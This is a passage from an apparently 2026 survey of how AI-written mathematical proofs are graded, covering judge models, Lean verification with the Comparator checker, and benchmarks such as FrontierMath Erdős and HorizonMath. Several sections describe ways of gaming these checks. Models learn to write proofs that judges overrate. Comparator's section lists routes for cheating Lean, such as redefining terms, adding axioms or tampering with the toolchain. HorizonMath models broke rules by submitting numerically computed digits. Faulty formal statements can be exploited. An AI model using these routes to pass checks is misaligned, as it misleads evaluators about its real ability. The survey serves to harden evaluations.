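In the example, the formula gives (0.31 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.20, which is the true score. A judge is too poor to be worth correcting when *s* − *f* is small, because dividing by it magnifies random error in the reported score. Llama 4 Maverick accepted about 98% of the good proofs in QEDBench and 75% of the bad ones, so *s* − *f* is about 0.23 and the correction multiplies any random error by more than four.

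The difficulty is finding *s* and *f*. They vary with the field, the problems and the system that wrote the proofs, so the values from a published study may not apply to a new test. It is safer to have experts grade a sample of the proofs being scored. Suppose they grade 100 of the 310 accepted proofs, chosen at random, and find that 61 are correct. They also grade 100 of the 690 rejected proofs and find one correct. The estimate of the true score is then

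0.31 × 0.61 + 0.69 × 0.01 = 0.196.

The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. If the experts had ignored the judge and graded 200 proofs picked at random from the whole set, it would have been 2.8 points, and they would have had to grade more than 500 to reach 1.7. So a judge that is wrong about two-fifths of the proofs it accepts can still save more than half of the experts' work.

Comparing two systems requires an expert-graded sample from each, because the judge may accept wrong proofs from one more often than from the other. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, the difference between their scores shrinks but their order stays the same. Systems that truly score 20% and 40% would appear to score 31% and 47%. But suppose one system is right 30% of the time and the judge accepts 15% of its wrong proofs. Another is right only 25% of the time, but it writes so persuasively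 that the judge accepts 25% of its wrong proofs. The better system would then score 39% and the worse one 42.5%.

The correction also relies on the experts' labels being right, and some are wrong. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined 200 proofs that other experts had labelled and found that five of the 42 labelled "valid" were invalid. One of the five, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, contained the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. A square cut in half horizontally, with only its lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The vertical cut stops halfway, yet no three rectangles share a corner, because the point where the cuts meet is a corner of the two lower rectangles but lies in the middle of the upper one's side.

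Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 proofs on which the unanimous rule and the human grader had disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the unanimous rule on 18. Another model's grades can't settle which verdicts were right, but the near-even split suggests that many of these proofs were borderline.

### Selecting and training against a judge

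A judge's error rate applies to proofs that weren't selected for their ability to pass. Many systems, however, write several proofs of a problem and submit the one that a judge scores highest. If a system writes 16 wrong proofs and the judge has an independent 15% chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%.

Luong and colleagues tested a harness in which, roughly, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a proof, checked it and fixed any errors it found. The harness ran up to 100 of these attempts in parallel and returned a proof only after it had passed five checks in a row. It returned a proof for 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, but the experts awarded only 24.8% of the points. The checking helped, since Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had scored 17.6%. However, passing five checks was very weak evidence that a proof was right, probably because the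 model kept missing the same errors when it reread its own work.

There is good evidence that a judge with a reference solution and marking scheme can pick out strong proofs, at least from a set of 16. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all of them. ProofGrader, using the reference solution and marking scheme, chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points out of 7. The best proof for each problem averaged 4.62, and the proofs chosen by a judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. An unsolved problem has no reference solution, though, and judges without one chose noticeably worse proofs.

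Training a model to raise a judge's score applies the same pressure many more times and also changes how the model writes. When Goel and colleagues rewarded a model for meeting rubric criteria, its research plans grew much longer until the researchers limited the length. A model rewarded by a proof judge could similarly learn to write proofs that the judge overrates, such as ones that follow the marking scheme closely and confidently state a false central claim. Developers who train a model with a judge should therefore report scores from experts, or at least from a different judge.

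### How the written policy sets the standard

Mathematicians disagree about how much detail a proof needs, so a judge's instructions have to set a standard. Nie and colleagues wrote a different grading policy for each of their three test sets, and each policy distinguishes minor errors from those that invalidate the proof.

| Test set | When is a gap minor? |
|---|---|
| Putnam (a university competition) | A competent reader can readily fill it without changing the method, and the problem didn't ask for the missing result |
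| Hard2Verify (olympiad-style problems) | It is a routine detail that a competent reader can readily fill |
| First Proof solutions | The proof states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, even if the missing argument is difficult |

A proof that skips a difficult lemma but explains how one might prove it would fail under the second policy and could pass under the third. The third is also more lenient than First Proof's referees, who failed a proof when they couldn't predict whether a repair would succeed. Two groups could run the same judge on the same proofs with different policies and report quite different scores, so a score means little unless the policy is published with it.

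The policies are part of a larger system for deciding which proofs are worth an expert's time. Nie and colleagues assume that correct proofs are rare and valuable, so they limit the share of correct proofs the judge may reject, for instance to 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong proofs as possible. Their method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from confirming them. A model first reads the whole proof, then each half and each quarter, and lists possible errors. A second call gives the model one possible error and the full proof, and the model decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or substantial. The system repeats this call 16 times for each error and rejects the proof if any error gets enough "substantial" votes.

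With GPT-OSS-120B and a 5% limit on rejecting correct proofs, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong First Proof solutions. Voting 16 times on each whole proof rejected only 36%, and raising the number of votes to 64 didn't help, which suggests that repeated votes can't find an error the model consistently misses. Grayzel's unanimous rule works with three judges and a reference solution. The equivalent rule here, with 16 votes and no reference, was to reject a proof if any vote was negative, and it rejected too many correct proofs to meet even a 10% limit.

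These gains save experts time. If 5% of candidate proofs are correct, an expert who reads them all reads 20 for each correct one. Voting reduces this to about 14 and OSVerify to about 9, by Nie and colleagues' formula. The First Proof figures are rough because the set has only 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one. Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they tested on. When they set it in advance using other Putnam proofs, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and only 2 of 50 correct ones.

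With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues tried it on, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main results still held after corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a number theory paper that had passed human review and 12 rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro.

### When models screen and people decide

The Ramanujan Challenge combined models and human graders on a large scale. Its organisers, most of them at the Technion in Israel, published ten number theory problems in July 2026. They had unpublished proofs of eight, and the other two were open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

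Language models read each submission first. One summarized the proof and listed possible problems, another did the same for the accompanying code, and a further step compared the two summaries for conflicts. Each of these two models saw only its own part, so that a mistaken idea in one part wouldn't influence the reading of the other. A mathematician then read the full proof along with the summaries and decided whether it was correct, partial or seriously flawed. Excluding those superseded by a later version, there were 137 submissions to the eight main problems. The mathematicians judged 54 proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed.

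Sorani and colleagues then tested whether the summaries would let a model make the final decision. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each graded every submission twice, once with summaries that the same model had written and once without.

| Result, averaged over the three models | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Written proofs: agreement with people | 66.2% | 63.3% |
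| Written proofs: flawed or partial proofs graded as correct, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Written proofs: correct proofs not graded as correct | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Code: agreement with people | 54.2% | 63.3% |

On written proofs, the summaries made the models stricter without making them more accurate. A list of possible problems gives a judge more reasons to reject a proof, whether or not the problems are real. OSVerify's separate step for confirming each error is meant to prevent such unfounded rejections. The summaries were more useful for code, although a grader who called every piece of code "partial" would also have agreed with people 54.2% of the time.

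If the organisers had let the models decide, the models would have marked down more than a quarter of the participants' correct proofs, with or without summaries. Having people make the decisions avoided that, but only one person judged each part of a submission, after reading the AI summaries and often with further help from OpenAI's Codex. A reviewer who has read a list of suspected errors may look less hard for others. Nobody graded a sample of the written proofs without the summaries, so there is no way to tell how often that happened.

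## Requiring proofs that a computer can check

Referees and judge models can overlook a false step in a proof. Some test makers therefore accept only proofs written in Lean, where a program checks every step, but someone still has to translate the question into Lean correctly.

### What Lean checks

This short Lean file states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
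  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement that if *a* and *b* are even natural numbers, then *a* + *b* is even. The other three lines are the proof. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, a number is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. The proof takes an *m* with *a* = *m* + *m* and an *n* with *b* = *n* + *n*, then gives *m* + *n* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*. The command `omega` does the arithmetic.

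Lean expands these lines into an argument with every step spelled out, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the last line gave *m* + *n* + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof.

People can also write `sorry` in place of a proof, which is how they record open problems. Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* includes a one-line example, `Transcendental ℚ (rexp 1 + π)`, which is the conjecture that *e* + π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

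Lean checks only the formal argument. If a comment above the theorem described it as a result about odd numbers, Lean would still accept the file. Lean also can't check whether Mathlib's definition of `Even` is the one the reader has in mind, whether the theorem is interesting, or whether somebody proved it a century ago.

### How a test checks a submission

A test can't rely on Lean accepting a file that the model wrote. The model could redefine `Even` so that every number is even, or add the theorem as an axiom, and Lean would accept either file. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built a checker called Comparator to catch such files.

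The test makers first write a trusted file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model submits a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox that limits what their code can do. It then checks that the statements and every definition they depend on are identical in both files. Next, it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones. Finally, it rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, ignoring whatever Lean reported on the model's own machine.

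Adamczewski and Bloom list the kinds of cheating that this procedure should stop. A model might tamper with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, submit code meant to change the verdict while the file compiles, or prove a theorem that only resembles the right one. It might also redefine a term, assume the result, or try to get an unchecked step past the kernel. Comparator is quite new. In December 2025, Rute (2025) described it on a Lean forum as in beta at best and didn't know whether anyone used it.

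Anyone who relies on the verdict still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Lean Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, describes an option to check the proof with a second, independent kernel, so that the guarantee holds if either kernel is correct. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely contains bugs, but that wrongly accepted proofs should be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise. That seems reasonable, because a model would have to find and exploit a bug in the kernel, whereas a single vague sentence can get a flawed written proof past a referee.

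### The 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his list of Erdős problems to measure AI progress. Many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were small changes to well-known methods. For FrontierMath Erdős he chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of that standard by August 2026.

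Bloom also made sure that solving one problem would not immediately settle another. But seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and a single new idea might conceivably settle all seven.

Fifty of the 68 formal statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library of problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom checked that each matched the original problem. At launch, Epoch AI warned that its staff weren't Lean experts and that these 18 might contain errors, and said it was looking for more reviewers.

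A model earns the point by proving either the conjecture or its negation. If only proofs of the conjecture counted, false conjectures would be impossible tasks, and nobody knew in advance which ones were false. One that turned out to be false was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large *n* is, but GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

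Questions whose answer is a value don't fit this format. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. A proof of one would disprove the other two, so solving this one problem could earn three points out of 68.

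Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run Lean and a computer algebra system, and it has a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. At launch, only GPT-6 Astra had solved any of the conjectures. It solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored 0%.

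A two-problem lead could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT-6 Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different setups. The table includes these attempts and the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
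| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, so GPT-6 Astra would probably get those two points again. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so we don't know whether they might sometimes succeed. The budget also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run because the harness underestimated the model's prices and let it spend more than $300, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five.

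People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark by 29 October 2026, according to its results page on Epoch AI's site. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of help, so it isn't a model's score.

The solutions could also contaminate later tests. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from after June 2026, and the first solution came later. For a newer model, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before the model's training data ended. But those tend to be the easier ones, so the newer model may score lower on the remaining problems than an earlier model did on all 68.

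### When the formal statement is wrong

Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement matches the original question. As Rute noted, a trusted file gives everyone the same fixed statement to prove, but that statement may be wrong.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the library, includes a simple example. Contributors needed to define a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote this condition for a polynomial *f*:

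```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The condition is that the coefficient of *xⁱ* is odd for every natural number *i*. No polynomial meets it, because in Mathlib a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. For example, 3*x*² + *x* + 5 ought to qualify because its nonzero coefficients are 3, 1 and 5, but it fails because its coefficient of *x*³ is 0.

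Suppose a famous conjecture says that every polynomial with odd coefficients has some property. With this definition, a model could prove it in a few lines by showing that there are no such polynomials. The kernel would accept the proof because it is valid, and Comparator would accept it because the faulty definition is in the trusted file too. The contributors fixed the definition by limiting *i* to powers up to the degree:

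```
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Formal Conjectures has fixed 291 faulty statements so far. In 252 of them (87%), the original problem was clear and the translation was wrong. The most common errors were missing conditions and confusion between "for every" and "there is". Others came from Lean's conventions. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they have no negative values. In 23 cases, the source relied on a convention experts take for granted, such as excluding small values. The remaining 16 errors were in the source. Erdős problem 728 was trivial as literally stated because it lacked an upper bound on two of its numbers.

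An ordinary word can also have several formal meanings. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which mathematicians can define in at least three ways. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for another. The statement was still open for the third definition when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote their paper.

Another weakness is that Lean can accept an uninformative answer when a question asks for more than a proof. If the task is to find all numbers with a certain property, a solver can answer "the set of all numbers with that property", and Lean will accept a one-word proof that this is correct. Someone therefore has to decide whether the answer is informative. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this problem because its tasks ask only for a proof or disproof.

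To catch faulty statements, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the library. More than a third of the library consists of small supporting statements that test definitions or develop their basic properties. A test that 3*x*² + *x* + 5 has odd coefficients, for instance, would have exposed the mistake above. The library's maintainers also run automated provers on the open problems, and when they inspect the "solved" ones, they mostly find faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy solution to an open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement before announcing anything.

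### How often statements are wrong

The best evidence is an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from the library's solved problems and supporting material. *Formal Conjectures* reports that 14 were unfaithful to the originals and calls this a lower bound.

| Effect of the error | Statements |
|---|---|
| Changes the meaning slightly, with no loss of difficulty | 7 |
| Makes the statement impossible to prove | 4 |
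| Weakens the statement | 3 |

In that set, a model gets credit only for a proof, so only the three weakened statements could earn it undeserved points. FrontierMath Erdős also gives credit for disproofs, so a mistake that turns a true conjecture into a false statement could do the same. If its statements had the same kinds of errors at the same rate, up to 7% of them could allow undeserved credit. Such errors aren't always easy to exploit, though. AlphaProof, an automated prover, disproved none of the 100 statements in any of its runs.

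The rate for open problems could be higher, because half of the audited statements were supporting material, which is usually simpler than a research problem, and because nobody has a proof of an open problem to test its statement against. It could also be lower, because Bloom chose or reviewed the statements in FrontierMath Erdős. He also wrote summaries of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, so it is unlikely that any of them exploited a trivial error. A faulty statement that no model has solved could still go unnoticed.

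A count of solved statements can exaggerate the number of solved problems even when every statement is faithful. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Of the remaining three problems, the agent had settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of another. The third was the problem about density.

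Left to Solve, a website launched in late November 2026 by an 18-year-old engineering student in France, shows an even larger gap. Anyone can set an AI agent to work on one of its problems, and the only test of a result is whether a proof checker accepts it. On 26 November, the site listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had a Lean statement. Its home page reported 368 accepted proofs, "mostly of known results", and no solved open problems.

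On 1 December, IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) reported 2,616 solutions, more than the number of open problems that had a Lean statement five days earlier. Unless the site had added hundreds of statements in the meantime, many of the solutions must have been repeats or proofs of known results.

The next day, in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), the blogger Richard DeMillo objected that thousands of the accepted proofs needed further review and that many were already labeled as answers to the wrong question. DeMillo is a critic of formal verification and gives no breakdown, so we can't determine the error rate from his post. But the site's own November figures are enough to show that accepted proofs and solved problems should be counted separately.

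It helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, because someone who already has a proof may unintentionally fit the statement to it rather than to the problem. For its proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, OpenAI used an existing statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical changes. OpenAI published ten other results with Lean proofs in August, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) points out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the problem.

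### What the format leaves out

Some problems are hard even to state in Lean because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Formal Conjectures has 251 files of extra definitions and lemmas to fill such gaps, but its coverage is still uneven. Of its 7,559 statements, 4,689 are tagged as number theory and only 180 as algebraic geometry. This is partly because nearly half of the statements are based on Erdős problems.

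A model can also find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version that followed had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that wasn't in Mathlib. Citing such a theorem takes a sentence on paper, but in Lean it has to be proved from what the library already contains. On a test with a $300 budget, a model could run out of money at that stage and get the same score as if it had found no argument.

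Partial progress also gets no credit. First Proof's referees passed ProofCouncil's partial solution to the weighted-sums problem, but a Lean checker would have rejected it. Adamczewski and Bloom also give no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, even though mathematicians would often regard such a result as the final answer on the conjecture.

A valid proof may be unreadable, unoriginal or badly sourced, so First Proof's referees score exposition and attribution separately. Lean does not check for these problems. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, but said it would take time to form a proper opinion. They describe their summaries of the solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers.

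### How fast formalization is improving

Models now write Lean proofs much better than they did in mid-2026. On 1 June, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's public formalization leaderboard with 45 problems solved. By 2 September, Axiom Math's prover led with 264. Most of these problems already have published solutions, so the leaderboard mainly tests whether a system can turn known mathematics into Lean. Some of the increase may come from new problems, because Lean invites people to submit them for later releases.

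Much of a model's success depends on whether it can run Lean while it works. *Formal Conjectures* compares models on the 100 audited statements, with and without access to Lean.

| Model | Without Lean | With Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |

When a proof fails, Lean reports where, so the model can fix that step and try again. Only 50 of the 100 statements are research results, so these scores don't mean that the models can formalize two-thirds of research mathematics. But Claude Opus 5 must have proved at least 18 of the research results, even if it proved all 50 of the other statements.

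It is harder to measure how much of a model's failure on an open problem is due to formalization. *Live Lean Triathlon* offers one way to find out, by giving models the formal statement alone, the statement with a proof outline in ordinary language, or the statement with a partial proof in Lean. If a model fails with the statement alone but succeeds with the outline, it can write the proof in Lean but couldn't find the argument. If it fails even with the outline, formalization is probably the obstacle. This comparison requires a known proof, so researchers can't run it on a problem that is still open.

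Other evidence suggests that formalization is becoming less of an obstacle. All ten results that OpenAI announced in August came with Lean proofs, and GPT-6 Astra found and formalized its two benchmark solutions in 15 and 16 hours. But many known results still lack a formal proof. In Formal Conjectures, 42% of the solved research statements have one. In a 10 September snapshot of the Erdős problem database, Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 576 resolved problems and 318 with a solution in Lean.

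AI systems also help write the formal statements, which creates more work for the people who check them. Most recent contributions to Formal Conjectures involved AI tools. On 26 November, another 55,471 problems on Left to Solve were waiting for a Lean statement. If AI systems translated them all and 14% of the translations were unfaithful, as in the audit, mathematicians would have to find almost 7,800 faulty statements.

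## Testing on questions nobody has answered

Nobody had solved any of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures when the test began, so no solution could leak into a model's training data. A model that solves one also produces a result mathematicians wanted. But an open question has no reference answer to grade against, and it may have no solution. The test solves the grading problem by requiring a formal proof that Lean can check. Other tests use problems whose solutions a simple program can check, or have models and volunteers judge the answers.

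### Hard to find, quick to check

Some problems have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. One example comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the January 2026 post that launched the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. In simplified form, the task is to take 4*n* − 2 points and join every pair with a red or blue line. No red line may be a side of *n* − 1 or more all-red triangles, and no blue line may be a side of *n* or more all-blue triangles. The solver submits the graph formed by the red lines.

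For *n* = 2 there are six points, no red triangles are allowed, and no two blue triangles may share a side. One solution splits the points into two groups of three, with blue lines inside each group and red lines between the groups. Any three points include two from the same group, so no triangle is all red. The only blue triangles are the two groups, which share no side.

With *n* = 25 there are 98 points and 4,753 lines. A program can check a proposed colouring in fewer than half a million steps by going through each line and the 96 triangles it belongs to. But there are 2⁴⁷⁵³ possible colourings, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so nobody can find a solution by trying them all.

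Checking a proposed colouring can show that it works, but it can't show that no other colouring would. If we keep the rules for *n* = 2 but use seven points, no colouring works, and a program can confirm this by trying all 2,097,152 of them. With 98 points, there are too many to try. If every model fails on a large case, the test makers can't tell whether the models are too weak or the object doesn't exist.

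### HorizonMath and the need for a second check

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark built around this gap. AI agents searched the literature for candidate problems, and human experts narrowed the list to 113. Ten of these have known solutions and are included for calibration.

Some of the other 103 problems ask for an object that nobody has found, and some ask the solver to beat a published record. Most ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only compute approximately. One such number is an integral with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula

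Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The checker normally requires agreement to 20 decimal digits, and this formula agrees to 140. Agreement isn't proof, but it makes coincidence very unlikely. A model that tried a billion formulas might match the first five digits thousands of times by chance, but it would almost certainly never match 20.

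A more serious problem is that a model can compute the integral numerically and submit the digits, which match perfectly but don't explain the result. A judge model therefore reads each submission and rejects any that use a forbidden method, such as numerical integration or a long constant typed into the code. The table shows how much this check affects the results.

| Model | Calibration problems solved, of 10 | Unsolved problems solved, of 103 | Matched the number but broke the rules |
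|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |

HorizonMath avoids expert graders, but its scores depend heavily on a language model's judgment of whether answers follow the rules. Without this judge, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have appeared to solve 60 problems instead of 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may accept an answer that exploits a loophole or reject a valid formula. Experts did verify all six new results, so false accepts, at least, seem to be uncommon.

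Six of the nine models tested solved none of the unsolved problems. Those six scored from 1 to 3 out of 10 on the calibration problems, which separates them a little, but a test made only of unsolved problems would have ranked them equal.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Working mathematicians contributed the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, usually from their own research. Epoch AI expanded the set from 14 problems in the pilot to 50 in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews each proposal, and problems can be rated from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have an even chance of solving the problem. Their guesses for the pilot ranged from one week to ten years, though many contributors warned that such guesses might be no better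 than noise.

Each problem has its own verifier, a program written to test proposed solutions. One verifier checks whether a polynomial of degree 23 has a particular group of symmetries, called M₂₃. When a problem asks for a method that works for every whole number, the verifier runs the submitted method on large cases for which nobody has a construction. Success on those cases is strong evidence of a general method but doesn't prove that one exists. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier variants with known solutions. It sells access to the verifiers, whereas HorizonMath's checking programs are public.

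Epoch AI originally wanted contributors to be at least 80% confident that each problem was solvable as stated. By July, it roughly estimated that between 10% and 40% of the problems were not, either because the object doesn't exist or because it is too large for the verifier. A perfect system would therefore solve between 30 and 45 problems in a set of 50, and nobody knows which ones. The mathematician Daniel Litt, a member of the board, points out in his Epoch AI commentary that this means nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated.

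The verifiers can also be faulty, and writing a reliable one for an open problem can apparently be a research task of its own. In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for a surface with many singularities (points where it isn't smooth). The other asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once, and Epoch AI had rated it a potential breakthrough.

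Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports the first success, which came in March 2026. The problem was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution using AI, and Brian planned to publish it. High Learning Rate's *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) describes another solution, in July, that Epoch AI counted only after two mathematicians turned the model's output into a full proof.

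By mid-August, people and AI systems had solved at least four of the problems.

| Problem | Who solved it | Epoch AI's initial decision |
|---|---|---|
| Brian and Larson's conjecture about hypergraphs | AI, used by Barreto and Price | Solved by AI |
| A description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group | AI, with a full proof by David Roe and David Turturean | Solved, with AI assistance |
| A polynomial with symmetry group M₂₃ | A team of mathematicians using AI | Solved by humans |
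| A Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places | Three people and Claude | Solved by AI, provisionally |

The number of problems that AI has solved depends on how Epoch AI assigns credit. One M₂₃ author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Under the rules at the time, Epoch AI credited humans unless the core ideas clearly came from AI. In September it added the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and recommended treating these as AI solutions in counts with only two categories. The M₂₃ solution seems to fit the new label.

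Epoch AI also dropped Brian and Larson's problem in July because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. In March it had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution, for a similar reason. These decisions may be right, but people are more likely to re-examine a problem's importance after a model has solved it, which could make the AI tally too low.

Epoch AI tried to guard against such shifts by publishing its caveats in advance. In its January post, it warned that a solution would count for less if people had supplied the main idea, if an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, or if a company had found it by running an enormous search. First Proof registered its estimates of difficulty for the same reason.

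### Questions without a checkable object

Most open questions don't ask for an object that a program can test. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a benchmark from such questions. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Automatic rules kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, and people chose the final 500.

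Many of the questions call for mathematical proofs. Others are about programming, history or science fiction, and some ask for the title of a book the asker only partly remembers. A question may be unanswered on Stack Exchange only because the people who could answer it never saw it. The researchers expected that models with good web search might quickly answer some of these questions.

To screen answers without a key, Nie and colleagues used a judge model in three stages:

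1. The judge reads the answer and infers what question it would fit, then compares that with the real question. This catches answers that miss the point.
2. The judge looks for factual errors, faulty arithmetic and bad logic.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage has three judgments, and an answer moves on only if all three are favourable. The researchers measured the method's accuracy on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, hiding the reference answers from the judge. Their published rates correspond to roughly these counts.

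| Judge | Answers passed | Correct answers among them | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with a simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 14 | 58% |
| o3 in three stages | 71 | 22 | 42 | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three stages, both must pass it | 40 | 16 | 49 | 85% |
| Reject every answer | 0 | 0 | 65 | 87% |

The last row is a hypothetical judge that rejects everything. It is more accurate than any of the real judges because only about 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so accuracy is a poor measure here. A more useful measure is how much reading the screen saves an expert. Of the answers that passed the best method's screen, 40% were correct, compared with 13% of all the answers, but the method discarded three-quarters of the correct ones. Some of the "wrong" answers it passed may have been right, since experts dispute about 15% of the exam's reference answers.

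The screen did worse on the real unsolved questions. At least one model's answer passed on 144 of the 500. Experts or the people who had asked the questions reviewed answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to only 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the judge could not look up. The true share may be higher than 10 in 91, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so reviewers finished more of the wrong ones. Even if models had correctly answered all 53 unreviewed questions, the share would be only 44%.

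The pass rates of individual models are almost meaningless. On Humanity's Last Exam, the three-stage o3 judge passed about 11% of the wrong answers. At that rate, a model that got every UQ question wrong would still pass on about 11% of them. OpenAI's o3-pro passed on 15%, and every other model passed on less than 9%. The correction for a judge's errors, described earlier for proofs, would give those other models negative scores, so the judge's error rates must have been different on the UQ questions. Nie and colleagues also found that different judges ranked the models differently, and they advise against using such judges alone to rank models.

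### When judging is easier than answering

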